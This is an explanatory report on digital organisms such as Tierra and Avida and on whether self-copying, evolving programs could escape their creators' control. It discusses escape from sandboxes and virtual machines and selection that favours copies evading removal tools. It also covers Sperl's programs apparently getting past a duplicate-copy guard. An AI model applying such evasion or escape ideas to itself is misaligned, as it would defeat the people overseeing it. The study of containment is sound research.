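# Could Artificial Life in Computers Run Out of Its Creators' Control? The Case For and Against Concern

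## What is a digital organism, and what would losing control of one mean?

Artificial life is the study of life through systems that people build. The American computer scientist Christopher Langton named the field in 1986 and organised its first conference a year later in Los Alamos, New Mexico. Some researchers build robots and other hardware. Others work with chemistry, for instance by trying to assemble cell-like systems from non-living molecules. The rest write software, which is the subject of this report.

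A digital organism is a computer program that copies itself. The copies vary and compete, so a population of them evolves. Biologists use digital organisms for experiments that would take too long in living things. In *Avida*, a guide to the software of that name, Ofria and Wilke report that a population of 10,000 programs can go through 20,000 generations a day on a desktop computer. A similar experiment with bacteria took over a decade. The ecologist Thomas Ray ran the first successful experiment with digital organisms at the University of Delaware at the start of the 1990s, and even then he raised the worry that such a program might escape its makers' control.

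### What natural selection needs

The idea of evolution inside a machine is much older than the field of artificial life. *Digital Genesis* (Taylor, Dorin and Korb, 2015) traces it to the mathematician John von Neumann, who designed a self-reproducing machine on paper in the late 1940s that could pass mutations on to its offspring. Nils Aall Barricelli, working in von Neumann's group at Princeton, ran the first substantial experiments on a computer between 1953 and 1956. According to the paper, Darwin's logic seems to apply wherever individuals differ, offspring inherit the differences, and some variants leave more offspring than others, even without cells or DNA.

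A program can meet these conditions literally. It replicates if it contains instructions that read its own code from memory and write the same code somewhere else. It varies if the copying sometimes goes wrong, and the variation is heritable because the copy will pass on the altered code when it replicates. Reproductive success differs because a computer's memory and processor time are limited, and a program that copies itself in fewer steps will fill more of the memory.

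Replication alone doesn't produce evolution, because selection needs differences between copies to act on. A quine, which is a program that outputs its own code, would produce a million identical texts if run a million times. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) mentions replicators made of wooden blocks and of model trains going round a track. Whatever a replicator is made of, it will never produce anything new if it copies itself perfectly.

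Self-copying programs may not keep evolving even when copying introduces errors. In Core War, a programming game from 1984, small programs compete in one simulated memory, and programs that copied themselves did well. Around 1990, Steen Rasmussen of Los Alamos National Laboratory built a version called Core World, in which the copy command occasionally wrote a random instruction. The programs seemed to evolve at first, but Ofria and Wilke report that they then copied code into one another until no working replicator was left. Core World had replication and plenty of variation, but it lacked dependable inheritance because any program could overwrite its neighbour.

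Some theorists would loosen the standard conditions. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* uses simulations to argue that natural selection can change a population whose members never reproduce. That may matter for the origin of life, but it matters less for runaway software, because people mostly fear the copying. Others have applied the standard conditions to AI. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose that AI risk assessments include a test of how far a system can evolve.

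### How Tierra works

Thomas Ray's *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991) introduced Tierra, the system in which self-copying programs first evolved successfully. Tierra is a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, with its own instruction set. It runs as an ordinary program on the real computer. Ray's most urgent reason for using a virtual machine was safety. Programs that evolved in the code of real machines might become viruses or worms, which might be hard to eradicate because their code would keep changing. To the real computer, programs on a virtual machine are data, and Ray considered them no more of a threat than a text file in a word processor.

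Ray also needed a language that would tolerate random changes, which almost always break ordinary machine code. The one he designed has 32 instructions, one for each five-bit pattern, so flipping a bit always turns one legal instruction into another. Redcode, the language of Core War, has far more instructions. Some versions have only about ten operations, but the instructions also contain numbers. Including those numbers, Ray's *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* counts about 100 billion distinct instructions.

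The second design choice was to have jumps search for a pattern instead of going to a numeric address. In most machine code a jump names an address, so it lands in the wrong place if the code shifts by even one position. In Tierra a jump instruction comes with a short pattern made from two kinds of "no-operation" instruction, written 0 and 1, which do nothing when executed. The system searches outwards for the nearest complementary pattern, such as 1110 for 0001, and resumes there. Ray took the idea from molecules, which bind where their surfaces fit and don't need coordinates.

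He then wrote one organism by hand. The ancestor is 80 instructions long, 48 of them no-operations that serve as labels, and it does nothing except reproduce:

1. It searches for the patterns that mark its own beginning and end, and subtracts one address from the other to get its length.
2. It requests a free block of memory of that length.
3. It copies itself into the block, one instruction at a time.
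4. It executes a "divide" instruction. The copy receives a virtual processor of its own and starts to run, and the original loses the right to write to it.
5. The original requests another block and goes round again.

The first replication takes 839 executed instructions and each later one 813, because the ancestor measures itself only once.

The organisms live in a memory space that Ray called the "soup", which held about 60,000 instructions in most of his runs. Each organism has exclusive permission to write within its own block, which stops the mutual overwriting that ruined Core World. Ray deliberately limited this protection to writing, so any organism can read and execute its neighbour's code.

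Processor time serves as energy. A routine called the slicer lets each organism in turn execute a few instructions, and the experimenter can set the size of this slice. If every organism gets the same slice, short programs have an advantage because they need fewer instructions to copy themselves. This advantage disappears if the slice is proportional to the program's length.

A routine called the reaper starts killing organisms when the soup is about 80% full. Newborn organisms join the bottom of a queue, and the reaper removes whichever is at the top. An organism moves up a place when it makes an error and can move down when it successfully executes either of two difficult instructions, so faulty programs tend to die early and old ones die eventually. The reaper frees a dead organism's memory but leaves its code there. Without the reaper, Ray told *Messenger*, the University of Delaware's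 magazine, "the creatures would live forever" and there would be no room for births.

Mutation occurs in three ways. The system flips a random bit somewhere in the soup about once in every 10,000 instructions executed. It also flips a bit about once in every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, so an 80-instruction program has a copying error in roughly one of every 12 to 31 offspring. Finally, instructions sometimes execute incorrectly, so that a command to add one adds two, or nothing.

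A run begins with a single ancestor. After about 400,000 executed instructions, some 375 organisms and their half-built offspring have filled the soup to the threshold. The reaper then starts killing organisms to make room for new ones. A variant succeeds if it leaves more copies, and no one scores the programs at any point.

### How Avida differs

Chris Adami had tried to get Tierra's organisms to evolve solutions to mathematical problems but kept hitting Tierra's limits. In 1993 he, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown started Avida, which keeps Tierra's general approach, including addressing by pattern. But Avida gives every organism a virtual machine with private memory, so it cannot access its neighbour's code. That makes experiments easier to interpret, but it removes the direct interference between organisms that made Tierra so lively.

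Avida also handles space differently, with the population living in a fixed number of cells, often on a grid, and one organism to a cell. When an organism divides, Avida puts the offspring in a nearby cell and kills any organism already there, which is the only way organisms die in the default setup.

The larger change is that the experimenter can reward useful work. Avida feeds numbers to the organisms, and an organism that outputs the result of a rewarded calculation (the default environment rewards nine logical operations) gets a faster processor. An organism with twice the "merit" of another executes twice as many instructions in the same time, so it reproduces sooner. Adami's *Ab Initio Modeling of Ecosystems with Artificial Life* describes runs that started from a 20-instruction ancestor able only to copy itself and ended with organisms several hundred instructions long that performed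 a good share of the 78 rewarded calculations. People choose what Avida rewards, much as a breeder would, but each organism still has to copy itself.

### Simulations, genetic algorithms and viruses

That last point separates digital organisms from several things that resemble them. In an ordinary ecological simulation, a rabbit is only represented by a row of numbers, and the program adds more rows according to the programmer's rules. A digital organism is physically present in the computer as a pattern of charges in memory, and that pattern causes another like it to appear. Adami compares it to a bacterium in a Petri dish, a real organism in artificial surroundings.

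Genetic algorithms are more similar to digital organisms. An engineer who uses one generates random candidate solutions, scores them, keeps mostly the better ones, alters those at random and repeats until something works. This process involves variation, inheritance and selection, so it is fair to call it evolution. But the candidates do nothing themselves, and the surrounding program does all the copying. Ray thought this was a severe limit, because organisms that cannot reproduce by themselves cannot discover ways of succeeding that the programmer never thought to score.

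*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) is a borderline case. It used a large language model to write and rewrite Core War programs to beat all the earlier champions. These programs may copy themselves around the memory during a battle, but an outside algorithm selects whose code goes forward, so by the definition used here they are bred programs and not digital organisms. *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (2026), by contrast, starts with random 32-byte programs that nobody designed to copy themselves, and self-replication emerges from mutation and from programs interacting in pairs.

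Computer viruses and worms copy themselves on real machines and spread over open networks. Ray wrote that they are capable of self-replication "but fortunately, not evolution". Adami makes the same distinction, noting that Avida's programs copy themselves imperfectly and ordinary viruses do not. Digital organisms have evolved, but not on an open network, and most of the worry is about a program that could evolve while spreading on one.

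Whether any of these programs is alive is a separate dispute. Ray would call a system living if it replicates itself and can evolve without limit, though he doubted that people would ever agree on a definition. Adami says outright that Avida's organisms are a form of life. Nobody needs to settle this to assess the risk. By Ray's test a computer worm is not alive, and it spreads anyway. How far a program gets depends on what it can copy, where it can run and how quickly people delete it, and none of that changes with the label. (What people might owe to such programs is another matter.)

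### Four meanings of "out of control"

Calling a program out of control can mean that it did something nobody predicted, that it escaped, that it is spreading and resists removal, or that it is doing serious harm. These meanings are easy to confuse, but none implies the next.

Digital organisms can behave in ways their creator did not predict and still be contained. The ancestor program that Ray wrote for Tierra gave rise to parasites he had not designed, which reproduced by running a neighbour's copying code. They could not leave Tierra, because they consisted of instructions that only its virtual machine could execute. The research aims to produce surprises of this sort, and Ray's own definition of synthetic life requires structures that the creator did not plan.

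A program escapes when it keeps running and replicating outside the environment its makers meant to keep it in. A Tierran organism saved to a memory stick has not escaped, because nothing on the stick runs it. A self-copying program that a student writes in ordinary code for one laboratory computer does escape if a wrong network setting lets it copy itself to the other eleven machines in the room. But every copy has the same name and contents, so a technician can find and delete all twelve in a few hours.

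Removal gets harder when copies appear faster than people delete them. The growth factor measures this as the average number of surviving copies per program per round. Suppose a program spreads on memory sticks, and each copy becomes three by the end of a month, counting itself. If users then delete half of them, 1.5 remain for each one at the start, and the population grows by half every month. Users would have to delete more than two-thirds to make it shrink. But if the program takes up only a few kilobytes and touches nothing else, it can persist for years as just a nuisance.

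Serious harm can occur without any of the others. A hospital might run a self-copying program on the same server as its patient records, with nothing like Tierra's reaper to limit the number of copies. The copies would use up the memory and take the records offline, even though the program did exactly what its code says and never left the machine where its makers put it.

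## What are the arguments for and against concern?

Thomas Ray argued both for and against concern, a paragraph apart. In *Living Together* (1995), part of his essay on synthetic biology, he wrote that people should see freely evolving artificial entities as "potentially dangerous to organic life" and always keep them in some kind of containment facility, at least until someone understands what they can do. He argued that evolution is selfish, with each species doing whatever helps it survive, regardless of the others.

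Ray then imagined digital organisms colonising the computers on the major networks, though he thought this "highly unlikely". They could spread like the internet worm, a self-copying program that ran through the network in 1988, and they could evolve ways round people's attempts to stop them. Getting rid of them might be very difficult. He doubted this would happen because a digital organism is merely data outside its virtual machine, and ordinary machine code is probably too brittle to evolve, since random changes nearly always break it. He added that the claim about brittleness "remains untested".

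Ray's point about data applies only to organisms built for a virtual machine. His point about brittleness applies to organisms that somebody might write in ordinary machine code, but it was a guess.

He didn't think confinement made organisms harmless, either. Their interests might still conflict with ours, so he wanted to restrict the peripheral devices that evolving programs can use. His extreme example was the film *Terminator 2*, in which military computers defend themselves using a nuclear arsenal as a peripheral device.

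### Why Ray trusted the virtual machine

Ray first planned to let his organisms compete in the memory of a real personal computer, according to *Artificial Life* (1992), a book about the field by the journalist Steven Levy. He would isolate the machine, label it "containment facility" and put metal bars over the disk drive and serial port. Late in 1989 he visited Los Alamos, where Christopher Langton and the physicist J. Doyne Farmer suggested that he simulate a computer instead. Levy points out that metal bars would not have ruled out negligence or sabotage, and that an organism that got onto a university mainframe could have moved on to the international network. The simulated computer that Ray came to rely on as a barrier was therefore a design choice, and another researcher could choose differently.

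In *The Virtual Machine* (1996), Ray gave three reasons why evolution would probably be impossible on a conventional computer:

1. The hardware doesn't flip bits in programs or make errors in its computations, so nothing mutates.
2. Randomly altered machine code soon crashes the computer.
3. Operating systems let programs start new ones but don't forcibly kill the old, so generations don't turn over.

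A determined person could modify a computer to bypass all three. Ray accepted that programs evolving on it might then spread to other computers of the same kind, as a virus does. But he thought they would probably stop evolving there, and perhaps stop reproducing, unless someone had modified those computers too.

Ray was confident enough to plan an experiment on the internet. Volunteers would run Tierra on thousands of machines, and the organisms would move between them. An organism could not access the disk, or any memory outside the block set aside for Tierra. If it tried to move to a network address, the software would substitute the closest address of a participating machine, according to Ray's *Network Tierra FAQ*. In *Containment* (1995) he compared the system to e-mail. Nobody controls the people who write e-mails, and some are malicious, but he argued that their messages do no harm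 to the network because they are just data. Still, he planned hard limits on how much each organism could send, and the computer company Sun Microsystems hired an outside security expert, Tsutomu Shimomura, to review the project.

Ray reported in *Security* (1995), his account of a workshop on the network project, that escape was the most common fear about the project but nobody at the workshop thought it realistic. They worried more about people, such as a hacker who might design an organism that reproduced well and also used the volunteers' machines to crack codes. Ray replied that selection would eliminate the organism or strip out its code-cracking function, because the extra work would slow its reproduction. Others thought a talented programmer might succeed anyway, and everyone agreed that a hacker could do so by flooding the network with such organisms.

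Shimomura opened that discussion by pointing out that designers know what they want a system to do and what they think it does, but it can be very hard to prove what it really does. This applies to the virtual machine too. It provides the "absolute security" that Ray described in 1996 only if the simulating software has no flaw that could let an organism's data run as ordinary code.

Some researchers still express the same confidence. Kumar and colleagues, who used a language model to breed programs for the game Core War, describe the game as "fully bounded within a sandboxed simulator". But the simulator confines only the programs, and Kumar and colleagues also suggest using the algorithm that bred them to discover real security exploits.

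### Farmer and Belin's warning

In *Artificial Life: The Coming Evolution* (1990), Farmer and the lawyer Alletta Belin predicted that a new class of organisms would probably emerge within fifty to a hundred years. People would design the first ones, which would then reproduce and evolve into something else. Farmer and Belin thought these organisms could have a larger impact than the industrial revolution or nuclear weapons, and might be either "the ugliest terrestrial disaster" or humanity's most beautiful creation.

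Farmer and Belin largely agreed with Ray about the technology of the day. They wrote that random changes almost always destroyed a computer virus, so viruses evolved mainly through programmers rewriting them. Laboratory organisms lived in specialised environments with no access to the operating system, a practice they said all responsible researchers followed. But they expected computers to become more common and more connected, and thought it likely that someone would eventually create a virus with "a robust capacity to evolve".

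They also mentioned that some of the cleverer viruses could already alter themselves in primitive ways. This weakens Ray's list of obstacles. A program that alters its own copies doesn't need faulty hardware to supply mutations, and it doesn't need an operating system that kills old programs if users are already deleting them. The remaining obstacle is crashes, so most of Ray's case depends on the brittleness of programs.

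Farmer and Belin thought people would build self-reproducing machines on purpose because the machines would be profitable, so their prediction doesn't depend on a laboratory accident. Their example was a NASA study of self-reproducing aluminium mines on the Moon, which concluded that 100 metric tons of starting material would be enough. They most feared military uses. Nations already find it extremely difficult to agree to dismantle nuclear weapons, and self-reproducing war machines might be impossible to dismantle even if everyone agreed to do so.

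This is a forecast, and its authors admitted that they were being deliberately provocative and might be wrong. They extrapolated the growth of computing power and expected machines to have roughly the raw power of a human brain by about 2025. They thought software was much harder to predict and would probably be the main constraint. If it needed only a few conceptual breakthroughs, they expected artificial life to fully emerge by the middle of this century.

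### Ethics as an open problem

A decade later the subject appeared on the field's own list of unsolved problems. Nine researchers, including Ray, Chris Adami and Steen Rasmussen, drew up fourteen of them after a conference. The last of the fourteen in Bedau, McCaskill and colleagues (2000), *Open Problems in Artificial Life*, is to establish ethical principles for artificial life. They sorted the issues into four categories:

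- *The sanctity of the biosphere.* Engineered systems that spread and evolve on their own "could rapidly and irreversibly change the biosphere", and people would find it difficult to assess the effects.
- *The sanctity of human life.* Research on artificial life will change how people understand life and death, and people may come to depend on artificial life systems.
- *The responsible treatment of newly generated life forms.* Public rules govern research on humans and animals, but artificial life has nothing comparable.
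- *The risks of exploitation.* Military and commercial uses are easy to imagine, and they may give researchers conflicts of interest.

The risk of escape comes under the first heading, which Bedau and colleagues extended to artificial systems such as the internet. Computer viruses already wreak havoc, they wrote, but "imagine how much worse they would be if they spontaneously evolved". They didn't say how a virus might start evolving or how likely that was. They added that artificial life was helping to develop defences, some of them modelled on natural immune systems.

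Thiel, Bergmann and Grey observe in *A Case for Investigating the Ethics of Artificial Life* that three of the four categories concern effects on the world outside the computer, and only the treatment of new life forms concerns the organisms themselves. They also argue that deliberation should start now, because nobody knows when artificial life will reach its more ambitious goals, and because technology has advanced faster than ethics before, as in genetic engineering.

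### The limits argument

Put as premises, the case against worrying runs like this:

1. Digital organisms depend on special machines, real or simulated, and cannot live anywhere else.
2. Evolution inside computers is too weak to produce dangerous abilities.
3. People can remove a program that spreads.

If all this is true, a digital organism is unlikely, at present, to get out of control and do lasting harm.

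One argument against concern, made by Ray, is that digital organisms depend on special machines. Another is that digital evolution is weak. Bedau and colleagues reported that many researchers believed digital life "falls far short" of the full potential of evolution in digital media. *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution* describes a run of Tierra in which the organisms grew longer but not more complex. This lack of evolutionary novelty offers some reassurance, but the organisms could still be dangerous, since a program needs very little sophistication to use up a computer's memory.

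Ray did not make the claim about removal, and he feared the opposite if organisms ever evolved on a network. The argument still depends on the claim to cover programs that escape without evolving. The 1988 worm did not evolve, yet it brought computers at many major universities and national laboratories to a standstill, as Farmer and Belin recalled.

All three premises would have to fail to produce the worst outcome, a program that spreads, evolves harmful abilities and resists deletion. But these failures might not be independent. If someone built a digital organism that could evolve in ordinary machine code, the first premise would fail, and further evolution might then cause the other two to fail.

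### The concern argument

The case for taking the risk seriously also has three premises:

1. Evolution produces things that designers did not foresee.
2. When people remove programs imperfectly, selection favours the programs that evade removal.
3. The harm could be irreversible.

The conclusion is that people should take precautions before anyone has shown that an escape is possible.

Tierra is good evidence that evolution produces surprises. Researchers at Los Alamos had told Ray that his instructions were too brittle and that mutations would stop the system. Ray told Levy that he had believed them and expected to need years to get any evolution. But when he ran Tierra on the night of 3 January 1990, it started evolving straight away. Soon a parasite only 45 instructions long was thriving, although Ray had thought that a program needed at least sixty or so to copy itself. The experts were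 wrong about brittleness in this case, but Ray had designed the language to be forgiving.

Natural selection favors programs that evade removal. Levy compares this to insects becoming immune to the pesticide DDT. Suppose each copy of a program becomes three in every round, and a removal tool then deletes 80% of them. The growth factor is 0.6, so the program is dying out. Now suppose one copy has a mutation that lets half of its descendants survive the tool, giving it a growth factor of 1.5. Starting with 1,000 ordinary copies and one mutant, about 6 ordinary copies and 58 mutants will be left after ten rounds. The tool has removed nearly all the ordinary copies, but most of the remaining programs are mutants that it can't control.

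The example holds only if a mutation can change how easy a program is to detect without breaking it. If every mutation is fatal, the survivors of each round are no harder to detect than the copies the tool deleted, so a tool that worked once will keep working.

Irreversibility has the least direct support. Bedau and colleagues raise it as a possibility for the biosphere, and Farmer and Belin raise it for weapons that nobody has built. A program that people can never fully delete may be only a nuisance. Irreversible harm matters because people could not learn from the mistake and put it right afterwards.

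### How both can be right

The limits argument is about how likely trouble is now, and the concern argument is about what to do when the future is uncertain. A person can accept both, as Ray did. He thought escape over the network was unrealistic, but still wanted traffic limits and urged researchers to confine anything that evolves freely.

The two sides' premises are harder to reconcile than their conclusions. The claim that people can remove any program that spreads contradicts the claim that programs can evolve until people can't remove them, unless the claims are about different programs. At the time they mostly were, since people were deleting ordinary viruses and digital organisms were evolving only in confinement.

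That separation may not last, because researchers have reasons to end it. Farmer and Belin wrote that making self-reproducing patterns more robust, so that they could evolve greater complexity, was probably the central problem in the study of artificial life. They also wanted ordinary software that could adapt, add to itself and survive changes. Achieving these goals would advance science and probably engineering, but it would also remove the brittleness that Ray relied on. A dispute in 2026 over AI systems that can evolve has revived the question of what selection would do to such software.

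## Could a digital organism survive outside the machine built for it?

The limits argument starts from the claim that digital organisms cannot live outside special machines. For organisms written in an ordinary computer's code, that claim rests on Ray's guess that such code is too brittle to evolve. Several people have since tested that guess, most of them using emulators (programs that imitate a real processor) and a few running their organisms directly on ordinary computers.

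### Why a Tierran organism is only data

A processor repeatedly fetches the number stored at the current address, looks up which operation it stands for, performs that operation and moves to the next address. The operation a number stands for depends on the processor. Ray chose the meanings of Tierra's instructions, which are five-bit numbers. An Intel chip would decode the same bits as unrelated operations and probably crash.

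The Intel chip executes the Tierra simulator, never the organism's own code. As Ray explains in *The Virtual Computer* (1995), the simulator represents each organism's processor as a record in memory, with four registers for addresses and numbers, a ten-word stack and a pointer to the next instruction. The simulator reads that instruction, works out its effect and updates the record or the soup.

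Translating an organism into Intel code wouldn't free it from Tierra, because Tierra handles much of the reproduction by finding the free block of memory, searching for the patterns and giving the newborn its processor. By contrast, *Self-replication and Computational Universality* points out that in cellular automata, which are grids of cells that all change by the same local rule, the replicator itself has to contain the machinery that builds the copy.

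An organism in a virtual machine can do only what the simulator carries out for it. If the simulator has no instruction for opening a file, no sequence of instructions will open one, however long the organisms evolve.

That guarantee depends on the simulator being written correctly. The simulator has to check, for example, that every address an organism writes to lies inside the soup. In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues ran random programs in a tiny emulated memory, where any address past the end wrapped round to the beginning. If a programmer forgot a safeguard like this, any of the many random programs in an evolution experiment might overwrite part of the simulator. The guarantee also doesn't cover peripheral devices that people connect to the virtual machine.

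A virtual machine is also software, so people can copy it. Ray counted this as an advantage, because he could move Tierra to each new kind of computer, whereas organisms written for a real chip would become obsolete along with the chip. An organism that depends on a virtual machine can therefore live wherever somebody has installed the simulator. Tierra's organisms can't install it themselves, since the simulator is not part of the code they copy. But in 2010 somebody wrote a program that carries its own interpreter and copies it along with itself.

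### Why ordinary machine code breaks

Ray called a machine language brittle if very few of the possible programs in it would work. Suppose a program contains the instruction "jump to address 200", where its copying loop begins. If a mutation flips one bit of that number, the jump may go to 72 or 456, and the processor will execute whatever is there. In the x86 code of ordinary PCs, one altered byte can also make the processor misread the bytes that follow, because instructions differ in length and nothing marks where one ends.

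Ray's *The Genetic Language* (1995) attributes much of the problem to operands, the numbers embedded in instructions. A machine instruction is typically 16 to 32 bits long, so there are tens of thousands to billions of possible patterns for at most a few hundred operations. DNA has 64 three-letter words for 20 amino acids, and many mutations change one word into another for the same amino acid. Ray suspected that a random swap among 64 words was more likely to produce something meaningful than a random swap among billions, but he had no data to support this.

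Tierra's 32 instructions contain no numbers. In *The Tierran Language* (1995), Ray describes how an organism that needs a number has to build it by flipping the lowest bit of a register and shifting the bits to the left. To make 5, which is 101 in binary, it can start from zero, flip, shift twice and flip again. Tierra also tolerates errors. If a jump finds no matching pattern, the system sets an error flag, ignores the jump and carries on. Ray considered this graceful error handling the first requirement for a language that can evolve.

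Thomas Ray acknowledged that Tierra's success had proved little. He had tested only one language, and although it evolved, he could not tell which of its features had helped. He later tried three more languages, which evolved to different degrees, and he still couldn't say why.

Ordinary software can tolerate some random changes to its code. Schulte, Fry and colleagues (2012), in *Software Mutational Robustness*, randomly deleted, copied and swapped pieces of code in 22 programs, 14 of them production software. On average, a program still passed its tests after 36.8% of the changes, and the figure was at least 21.2% for every program. This held for both source code and assembly instructions. Some changes were also useful. The researchers planted bugs in 11 programs and made 5,000 variants of each that still passed its tests. For eight of the programs, at least one variant fixed a bug that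 those tests did not cover.

*Darwin Inside the Machines* (Iliopoulos, Ször and Adami, 2011), an analysis of evolving malware first presented in 2008, gives a far less favourable estimate, that x86 code tolerates only a fraction of one percent of mutations. The three, one of whom worked for the security company Symantec, wrote that evolution works best when 10% to 40% of mutations are neutral, meaning they do no harm.

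Much of the gap probably comes from the size of the pieces being changed. Schulte and colleagues moved whole statements or instructions, each already valid, while a bit flip can turn a valid instruction into a different one or into nonsense. Iliopoulos and colleagues similarly thought that malware could not evolve by mutating its binary code, but that it might by taking in whole functions that already worked. They built nothing to test this. Schulte and colleagues did not test programs that copy themselves, which must also produce a working copy.

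### Brittle programs can still multiply

A short calculation separates two things that the word "brittle" tends to run together. Suppose a program has L instructions and makes R copies of itself in each round. Each instruction mutates with probability u during copying, and a share d of mutations is fatal. An instruction then avoids a fatal mutation with probability 1 − ud, and all L of them do so with probability (1 − ud)^L. The growth factor is therefore

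R(1 − ud)^L.

This assumes that mutations strike independently and that nobody is deleting the copies. For a program the size of Tierra's ancestor, with L = 80 and R = 2, it gives these results:

| Mutation rate u | Fatal share d | Growth factor | Copies that are living mutants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 1.34 | 22% |
| 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 1.8% |
| 0.001 | 0.5 | 1.92 | 3.8% |
| 0.001 | 0.95 | 1.85 | 0.4% |

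At the high mutation rate, brittleness determines whether the population survives. The tolerant program grows by a third each round, while the brittle one shrinks. At the low rate, both nearly double each round, but the brittle program produces about a tenth as many living mutants, and selection can act only on those.

Brittleness therefore limits evolution, not replication. If copying is perfect, u is zero and the growth factor is R, however brittle the code is. This is how ordinary worms can spread without evolving. Longer programs must copy themselves more accurately. With two copies per round and 95% of mutations fatal, the 80-instruction program survives as long as fewer than about one instruction in 110 mutates. A program of 8,000 instructions would need a rate below about one in 11,000, but computers copy files far more accurately than that.

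### Real instruction sets in emulators

Unlike Tierra and Avida, which start from an ancestor that a person wrote, *Computational Life* starts from random programs. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, most of them at Google, filled a simulated "soup" with 131,072 of them, each 64 bytes long. In every round, or epoch, the computer paired programs at random, joined each pair end to end, ran the result as one program and cut it in two again. Because code and data shared the same memory, a program could rewrite itself or its partner. No outside process scored or copied the programs.

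The main language was BFF, an extension of a minimal language called Brainfuck. Only ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions and the rest do nothing, so a program can contain many random bytes and still run. In 40% of 1,000 runs, self-copying programs took over the soup within 16,000 epochs. Switching off random mutation made little difference, and the researchers concluded that the replicators arose mainly because programs modified themselves and one another.

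Members of the same Google group have since revised that conclusion. In 2024 they could recognise replicators only when they took over the soup. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, used a detector that tests individual programs, and compared the soup with plain random sampling. The soup went through about 5 million programs on average before the first replicator appeared, while drawing programs uniformly at random took 29 million. But when the researchers made half of the bytes instructions, random drawing took only 450,000, and a further adjustment reduced that to 94,000. Random drawing could therefore produce a replicator without interaction, although the replicator still needed interaction to spread.

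That tells us how common replicators are in a forgiving language, but the runs that bear directly on Ray's guess used the instruction sets of real chips. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues placed random 16-byte programs on a grid and let neighbours interact on an emulated Z80, an eight-bit processor made by Zilog. Replicators emerged in waves. The early ones copied themselves by pushing values onto the stack, and were usually displaced by replicators that used the chip's block-copy instructions. Replicators also emerged with the instruction set of another old chip, the Intel 8080, and consisted of the same two bytes repeated.

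No replicator arose in SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, or in a modified version of it, even after billions of executions. The shortest replicator the researchers could write in SUBLEQ was 60 bytes long, while the modified version allowed one of 25 bytes. When they inserted a replicator by hand, though, it often took over quickly. Like a program with a large d and a small u, it could multiply in a language where no replicator had arisen on its own.

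*Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* follows the emulated Z80 for much longer, with 524,288 programs and a million epochs. The first successful replicators filled all 32 bytes with copying instructions, so most mutations damaged them. Later ones used a block-copy instruction that needed only a few bytes. They survived random mutations more often, whether the researchers changed one byte, four or eight, and they took over even when programs got no reward for solving problems. When the researchers removed that instruction from the language, the programs evolved a copying loop built from a simpler instruction, which spread much more slowly. Selection can therefore lower the share of mutations that are fatal, even when the language stays the same.

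These results are evidence that a real chip's instruction set can support evolution. They are weaker evidence about real computers, because the emulator tolerates errors much better. It wraps stray addresses back into valid memory, stops each run after a fixed number of instructions and starts the next with a fresh processor. On a PC, the operating system usually shuts down a program that writes to the wrong address, and an endless loop runs until somebody stops it. In effect, the emulator supplied the graceful error handling that Ray had built into Tierra.

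These experiments also lack one of Tierra's barriers. No real chip can run Tierran code directly, but the programs that evolved here consist of real Z80 instructions, so only the emulator confines them. This is no cause for alarm when a program is 16 bytes long, copies itself into the next 16 bytes of memory, and needs the emulator to start it.

### Evolution on ordinary computers

*Taking the redpill* (Sperl, 2011) reports a 2010 experiment that did not use a virtual machine. Thomas Sperl wrote self-copying programs for Windows XP that mutated their own copies, because a computer makes almost no copying errors. The mutations occurred in a code more tolerant of changes than raw x86 code, and each program translated this code into x86 instructions when it ran. This gets around Ray's objection about brittleness without modifying the computer.

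All the copies stayed in one folder. Sperl's "guard" programs did roughly the same job on Windows as the reaper does in Tierra. They closed error messages, ended endless loops, deleted old files and killed three-quarters of the running processes whenever there were more than 350.

After some hundreds of generations in Sperl's first long run, all the programs were identical because one mutation had disabled the mutation routine itself. The growth formula would predict this, since a program that copies itself perfectly loses no offspring to bad mutations. Its descendants crowded out all the others, and evolution stopped. The emulated Z80 programs had instead come to tolerate errors.

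Sperl then added a guard that found and removed identical copies. He roughly estimated that the next run lasted 400 to 600 generations. At the end, the programs differed from their ancestor by an average of 192 mutations. But selection was weak, and he thought most of the surviving changes were neutral. One of the two changes he examined only allowed three extra characters in file names. He said the most important open question was whether such programs could develop new abilities.

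He also estimated robustness by comparing how often mutations had become common in working code and in padding, where they do no harm. He reported 0.115 for an earlier program that mutated raw x86 code and 0.424 for his own, although his published counts imply that the second figure should be about 0.63. The first figure would mean that raw x86 code tolerates more than a tenth of mutations, many times the estimate of Iliopoulos and colleagues, but it is based on only ten mutations, too few to be reliable.

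A later experiment gives an independent check on the tolerant code. In *Imitation of Life*, Sperl (2011) raised the mutation rate in a population whose members could each have three offspring. The population died out when roughly 85% to 90% of offspring carried at least one mutation. If all three offspring would otherwise have survived, the growth formula implies that about half of all mutations, including those in idle parts of the file, were fatal. The code was therefore far less brittle than Ray had in mind. In another test, mutations switched on stretches of inactive random code, up to 33 instructions at once, and the programs kept reproducing.

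About seven and a half hours into a twelve-hour run, some of the programs began to get past the guard against identical copies. Sperl took this as a sign that such organisms can evade controls very quickly. He may be right, but it happened once and he did not analyse the mutated code, so nobody knows what the mutation did or why the guard missed those programs.

*Self-Replicating Neural Programs* (Schmidgall, 2021) provides better evidence of adaptation. Each program trains a small neural network to write out the program's own text, saves two altered copies and runs them. The programs are ordinary processes on the computer, and a supervising program stops the oldest whenever there are more than 16. Over a run of 500 programs, the average time to reproduce fell from 175 seconds to 41, mainly, it seems, because the networks came to learn in bigger steps. Brittleness was not a problem because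 mutation changed only four settings, such as the learning rate and the number of neurons, and left the rest of the program alone. This also meant that the programs could get faster but could not evolve into a different kind of program.

| Experiment | Where the programs ran | What evolved |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and colleagues | Simulated soups, including an emulated Z80 | Replicators from random code, then better replicators |
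| *Coevolution of self-replication and function* | Emulated Z80 | Replicators that tolerate mutation and solve problems |
| Sperl, first experiments | Directly on Windows | Loss of mutation, then mostly neutral change |
| Sperl, later experiments | Directly on Windows | Possible evasion of one guard, never explained |
| Schmidgall | Ordinary processes under a supervising program | Faster reproduction |

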